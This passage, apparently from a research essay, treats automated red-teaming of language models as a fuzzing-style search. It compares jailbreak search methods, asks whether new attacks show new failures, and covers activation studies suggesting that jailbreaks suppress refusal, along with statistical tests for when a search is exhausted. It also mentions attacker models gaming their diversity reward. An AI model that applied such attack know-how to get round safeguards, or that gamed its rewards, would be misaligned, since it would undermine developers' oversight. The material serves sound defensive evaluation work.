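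A wider search may also do better on new targets. With ten attempts per request, CoFiBreak succeeded on 71% of one set of requests against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 24% for SEMA. But against GPT-5-mini, SEMA did better on the same requests, succeeding on 27% compared with 20% for CoFiBreak.

But a label describes an attack, not the fault that let it succeed. Some entries on the list don't even describe an approach. One that Song and colleagues define covers requests for suppliers of illegal goods, which is a topic. Another covers direct requests for help with something illegal, which is barely a strategy. If the targets guard some topics better than others, that could explain part of the difference between their lists.

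A strategy can also be present in an attack without helping it succeed. CoFiBreak's attacks are conversations. To protect the success rate, Song and colleagues designed the reward so that an attacker could add a neglected strategy to one message while keeping the strategy that already worked. But this makes the diversity reward easy to earn. A conversation could succeed because of its first four messages and earn that reward for the fifth, just as the maths model earned its reward for text after the answer. The independent list wouldn't expose this, since the labelling model would find the added strategy and quote it correctly.

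Researchers could adapt Chen and Groce's shrinking step by deleting one labelled element at a time from each successful attack and running the shortened version several times, since a model's replies vary. If the attack worked as often without the element, they would drop its label. Counting only the remaining labels would still measure strategies, but more reliably, because it would exclude additional strategies that didn't contribute to the attacks' success.

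### New combinations of known elements

The 397 entries come from *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a 2026 paper in which Dabas and colleagues break attacks down into a dictionary of elements they call skills. They observe that a single conversation, or even a single message, can combine several skills. On this view, an attack that looks new may be mostly a new arrangement of known skills.

That makes the number of distinct attacks a poor measure of discovery. With 397 elements, there are about 79,000 possible pairs and more than 10 million possible sets of three. An attacker could produce new combinations for years without adding an element to the dictionary.

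A new combination of features can still be a new failure. An image viewer might handle very wide images and compressed images correctly but crash on images that are both. Fixing how it handles either feature alone wouldn't necessarily help, because the fault is in how the two interact. The bug AFLSmart found in WavPack was similar, since triggering it required a second format section with particular settings.

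Researchers could test whether a combined attack on a language model is a new failure by trying its elements separately and together. Suppose one element alone succeeds on 20% of requests and another alone on 30%. If they work independently, an attack with both should succeed on about 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%. A rate near 44% would suggest that the combination is just two known attacks in one message. A rate of 90% would mean that the elements have an effect together that neither has alone, and a developer would need to test repairs against the combination as well as the parts.

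The distinction also affects how to train a target model. Dabas and colleagues built their dictionary to help models withstand attacks they haven't seen. If most future attacks recombine known elements, training on many combinations of those elements should protect a model better than training on a long list of complete attacks. But even training on every combination would not address any weaknesses that involve elements missing from the dictionary.

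### Repairing a model to tell its weaknesses apart

To run the equivalent of the cxxfilt experiment on a language model, researchers can train the target to refuse one set of attacks and then try the others. The cross-attacks between Active Attacks and an ordinary GFlowNet attacker were a test of this kind. Results are harder to interpret than in software because training doesn't make a small, well-defined change. It may teach the model to recognize only the wording of the attacks it saw, or to refuse anything remotely similar. A good test therefore needs two controls: unseen attacks that use the same strategy as the training set, and harmless requests written in a similar style.

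| Unseen attacks, same strategy | Attacks with the new strategy | Harmless requests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | Get answers | The strategies share a weakness |
| Fail | Still work | Get answers | The strategies exploit different weaknesses |
| Still work | Still work | Get answers | The model learned only the wording, so the test is inconclusive |
| Fail | Fail | Get refusals | The model refuses too much, so the test is inconclusive |

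Another copy of the target should get the same amount of training on unrelated material, because any further training can break a fragile attack. The test should also run in both directions, because a repair for the old attacks may leave the new ones working while a repair for the new attacks stops both. That result would mean the new search had found a broader version of the old weakness.

Suppose a developer collects 100 working attacks from an old search and 100 from a new one, then trains the target to resist half of the old ones. If only 2 of the 50 old attacks left out of training still work, but 60 of the new ones do, the new search has probably found at least one weakness that the old one missed. The developer can then train the target against some of those 60, check which of the others still work, and repeat. The number of rounds gives a rough count of failure classes.

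A quicker kind of repair changes the model's internal activations while it runs, without training. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, used this method to compare very different types of attack on open models released between 2023 and 2024. For each type, they recorded the model's activations on the same harmful requests with and without the attack, then averaged the differences to get a vector representing the attack's effect on the model. They subtracted this vector from the model's activations while it responded to other types of attack that had previously succeeded.

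Vectors from one type of attack substantially reduced the success of the others, far more than random vectors of the same size did. Qwen1.5-14B consistently refused after the change. The effect extended to attacks that used strings of meaningless characters, which share no wording or strategy with the rest. Ball and colleagues suggest that different attacks may succeed through a shared mechanism. One candidate is that they make the model represent the request as less harmful. Other interpretability research has traced most known attacks to the suppression of a single "refusal feature".

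If that is right, a long list of strategies could exploit very few weaknesses. But the same caution applies as with training, because a vector that pushes the model towards refusing in general would stop unrelated attacks too. The vectors also overlapped only partly, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66, depending on the model. If the vectors share one common component and otherwise differ independently, a similarity of 0.6 means this component accounts for about 60% of each vector's squared length. The other 40% could reflect differences between attacks.

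Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) emphasize those differences in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They concluded from experiments on Gemma-7B-IT that different attack methods exploit distinct, nonlinear features of the prompt. An average difference between activations could easily miss such features. The two results are compatible if attacks reach a common refusal mechanism by separate routes. A developer could then either strengthen the mechanism, which might stop many attacks at once, or block the routes one at a time.

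Whether those attacks count as one failure class or several depends on how broad a repair may be. Rewriting an image viewer in a language that prevents memory errors might remove fifty bugs, but engineers would still call them fifty bugs because each has its own small repair. Researchers studying cxxfilt could use such repairs because the tool's developers had already written them. Nobody has an equally natural unit of repair for a language model, so any count of its failure classes depends on the repair method. The most useful count for a developer comes from the method they plan to use.

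## What does it show when a search finds nothing new?

At some point in a search, the number of failure classes found stops rising, however a developer counts them. This is good evidence that running the same search a little longer would find little more. It is much weaker evidence that the target has few failures left to find, because a collapsed search also stops finding anything new.

### The discovery curve

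A discovery curve plots the number of distinct classes found against the number of tests run. If class *i* turns up in each test with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number found after *n* tests is

S(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a target has ten classes of failure, and each turns up in one test in 1,000. One search keeps finding them at that rate. Another collapses after 1,000 tests, and from then on each class it has missed turns up only once in a million tests.

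| Tests run | Classes found by the steady search | Classes found by the collapsed search |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 2,000 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| 4,000 | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| 8,000 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

Both curves flatten, and the collapsed search's curve flattens sooner. Only someone who already knew there were ten classes could tell which search had finished.

Fuzzing researchers have sometimes treated the level where coverage flattened as the maximum a fuzzer could reach. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) call this unsatisfactory because new behaviour becomes exponentially harder to find as a search goes on.

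### The Good–Turing estimate

A search's own record can be used to estimate the chance that its next test will show something new:

chance of something new ≈ classes that have appeared exactly once / tests run

To see why, we can pick one test from the record at random and pretend it came last. It would have shown something new only if its class appeared nowhere else in the record. The share of such tests is the number of classes that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of tests.

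Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented the Good-Turing estimator. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it through their wartime work on the Enigma cipher. Ecologists use it to estimate what share of the animals in a forest belong to species they haven't recorded. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing by treating each input as an animal and each path, branch or bug as a species.

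When a fuzzer has found no bugs, Böhme counts paths or branches instead. Triggering a first bug is one way for a test to show something new, so the probability of a first bug can't be higher than the probability of seeing anything new. Residual risk is Böhme's term for the chance of finding a bug after a search has found none. In tests on six programs, totaling 8.2 months of fuzzing with AFL, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

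The estimate can be far too high when one run reaches many new branches at once. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the 100th run enters a long, unexplored part of the program. The number of branches seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one branch seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03.

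The difference can be large. When they fuzzed the database SQLite without coverage feedback, the true chance of reaching new code fell below 1 in 1,000 after about six minutes. Their estimate fell below that level after seven minutes, but the Good–Turing estimate took almost six hours. An estimate that is too high wastes computing time, but it doesn't make the program look safer than it is.

### Two sets of 10,000 attacks

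Suppose two attackers each write 10,000 attacks on the same target, and a developer sorts the attacks by strategy:

| Attacker | Strategies seen | Strategies seen exactly once | Good–Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wider | 40 | 12 | 0.0012 |

The wider attacker should produce a new strategy about once in the next 830 attacks, while the collapsed attacker appears to have no new ones left. Someone who read the estimate as a measure of the target's safety would find the collapsed attacker's result more reassuring, even though that attacker tried only 3 strategies and the wider one tried 40.

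Both estimates may be accurate. They describe what each attacker is likely to write next, and the collapsed attacker is unlikely to write anything new. A fourth strategy might work against the target every time, but it will barely affect the estimate if the attacker uses it once in a million attacks.

The same thing happens in software. In the earlier test on a small function with five paths, AFL never reached the fifth. If it had taken each of the other four at least twice, its Good–Turing estimate would have been 0. That would have been almost exactly right for AFL, which had very little chance of reaching the fifth path, but a different fuzzer reached it easily.

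*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states that the residual risk applies to an adversary with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. The paper also suggests that certification companies could set thresholds for allowable residual risk. If developers could choose their own search, the narrowest one would make the threshold easiest to meet, so a certifier would need to specify the search as well as the threshold.

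For language models, the estimate also depends on how the developer sorts the attacks into classes. The estimate is 1 if each of 10,000 differently worded attacks counts as its own class, but 0 if the same attacks are grouped into seven broad strategies, each used many times.

### When the search changes as it learns

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every test comes from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption, because each seed it saves changes the inputs it generates next. The resulting error is called adaptive bias. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, measure it by running the same fuzzer with and without coverage feedback. The bias at any point is the number of new classes expected from the next input with feedback, minus the number expected without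 it.

According to *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021), a fuzzer's chance of finding a particular error rises over time, so old results can make the current risk look too low. Suppose a fuzzer's first 90,000 inputs all fail a file header check in a few common ways. It then finds a valid header and makes 10,000 more inputs from it, which reach 20 paths once each. The risk estimate is 20/100,000, or 0.0002, if it includes every input, but 20/10,000, or 0.002, if it includes only the latest 10,000.

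For an attacker that is collapsing, the error can go the other way. In the earlier table, three or four of the classes that the collapsed search found in its first 1,000 tests would probably still have appeared only once after 8,000. The estimate would then be about 0.0004, roughly 100 times the true chance of finding something new, because the record would still include the more varied tests from before the collapse.

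Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz proposed two kinds of correction. One restarts the counts as the search changes, and the other makes a separate estimate for each seed and averages them. Lee and Böhme later tested both on eight programs, along with a version of the second that uses their own way of counting:

| Estimator | Typical error with coverage feedback |
|---|---|
| Restarted counts | About 2,600 times too low |
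| Average over seeds | About 70 times too high |
| Average over seeds, with Lee and Böhme's counting | About 33 times too high |

Restarting the counts gave a result at least 100 times too low on every program, which is more dangerous than a result that is too high. The averages are too high partly because a new seed the fuzzer hasn't yet mutated gets a default estimate of 0.5.

Another approach, from *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues), treats one fuzzing run as several shorter runs without feedback and projects the trend forward. It reduced the error on four of five programs.

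The total number of classes still unseen is also hard to estimate. One proposed rule is to wait until the number of classes seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. At that point, feedback is supposed to matter little, and there should be no more unseen classes than classes seen once. With 1,000 equally common classes, this happens after about 2,000 tests, when about 271 classes have been seen once, 271 twice and 135 not at all.

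Attanayake and colleagues plan to test this rule by comparing runs with and without feedback, and by fuzzing generated programs whose reachable code is known in advance. The rule is still a hypothesis, and a collapsed attacker could satisfy it trivially. If an attacker has used each of its three strategies thousands of times, the number of strategies seen exactly once and the number seen exactly twice are both zero, and therefore equal.

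Better statistical models haven't solved the problem either. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, fitted six distributions to data from seven programs. The best-fitting distribution estimated reachable coverage no more accurately than existing methods.

### Why each further bug costs more

A search can also find nothing new when it hasn't collapsed and failures remain. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 programs. They found that each additional discovery takes exponentially more work. Doubling the number of machines tends to add a fixed number of discoveries, whether the search already has one machine or a thousand.

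The data included six-hour runs on 263 open-source programs and on 25 programs with one known vulnerability each. Each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of programs that crashed, and about the same number of known vulnerabilities found. Some results were worse. On Wireshark, for example, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

Finding the same bugs again is comparatively easy. Using 512 machines instead of one cut the time needed to make 166 of the fuzzing runs crash from almost six hours to less than a minute.

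Böhme and Falk explain the difference by how unevenly failures are distributed. A few are very common, and many are extremely rare. Suppose the most common class turns up in one test in 1,000, the next in one in 2,000, the next in one in 4,000, and so on without end. The formula for the discovery curve then gives:

| Tests run | Expected classes found |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.4 |
| 4,000 | 3.3 |
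| 8,000 | 4.3 |
| 16,000 | 5.3 |

In this model, each doubling of search time finds about one new class on average, but about a third of doublings find nothing new. A team that fuzzes for a week and then finds nothing new in a second week could therefore still have an unlimited number of classes left to find.

Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by dividing the times recorded in ordinary runs, which assumes that machines share every new seed instantly. Real machines would do worse, so the computing power needed is probably higher than they estimated.

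The straight line isn't completely reliable, though. On libxml2, coverage began to rise faster partway through, and extending the runs to three months showed two separate straight lines. Coverage can speed up after a slow stretch if the fuzzer reaches a new part of the program.

The law also assumes that the fuzzer stays the same. One practitioner who commented on the results pointed out that better mutations and feedback can make a bug orders of magnitude easier to find. When a search stops finding new bugs, changing the method may therefore be a better use of money than adding machines.

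### Checks that separate exhaustion from collapse

Since the record of one search can't settle the question, a tester has to change something and see what happens. Four changes are useful:

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from different seeds or a different initial model | That the first search stopped early, if the new one finds more | That nothing is left, since both may have the same blind spots |
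| Run a second kind of search | That the first search missed failures, and roughly how many | Anything about failures that neither search can reach |
| Plant known failures | Which kinds of failure the search misses | How well it finds failures unlike the planted ones |
| Repair the easy failures and search again | Whether they were taking up the effort or hiding other failures | That the target is safe, if the new search finds nothing |

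After a restart, the tester should compare what the searches found as well as how much. In *Peeling Off the Cocoon* (2026), adding a different selection of seeds let a fuzzer reach code that the usual set had missed, even when total coverage barely improved. But starting more copies of the same search may achieve little. *FunFuzz* (2026), a study of fuzzing compilers with language models, found that adding independent instances mostly produced tests of the same regions. An attacker built on a different model is a stronger check than the same attacker with a new random seed.

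A second kind of search provides more information if the tester counts the overlap. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many of a second catch have marks. For two searches, the estimate is

total ≈ found by the first × found by the second / found by both

In the core directories of Anthropic's open-source test, the assigned agents found 21 vulnerabilities and the coordinating agents found about 132, with 12 in common. If the two searches were independent, the estimated total is about 230, of which they found about 141 between them. If both were better at finding the same easy bugs, the overlap would be larger than chance would produce, and the real total would be higher than the estimate.

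New tools also keep finding bugs in programs that older tools have searched for years. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* gives the encryption library OpenSSL as an example, and argues that the number of bugs found is limited by the available tools, not by the supply of bugs. AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the flood of correct reports that the maintainers received in 2026 also supports it.

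Böhme and Falk's 25 programs show why it is useful to test a search on known failures. The fuzzer found the vulnerability in the network library c-ares within 20 seconds in all 20 runs, but it never found the ones in the font library harfbuzz or the colour library lcms. Someone who didn't know about those two vulnerabilities might have taken six hours without a finding as a good sign.

A developer could train a copy of the target language model to fail in ten chosen ways and count how many the attacker finds. Finding all ten would be encouraging, but a search that finds only 74% of such failures would still have about a 5% chance of finding all ten. The planted failures might also be easier to trigger than natural ones.

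The last check works only if the search can change direction after the repair. The auditor in the opening example reran the lopsided search unchanged, so finding no failures meant little. Samvelyan and colleagues reran their full search on a retrained model, and it found new attacks that worked.

For the same reason, the tester should train a new attacker from the original model after a repair. If a collapsed attacker continues training and all its attacks fail, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, and the attacker may keep repeating the attack that the repair blocked.
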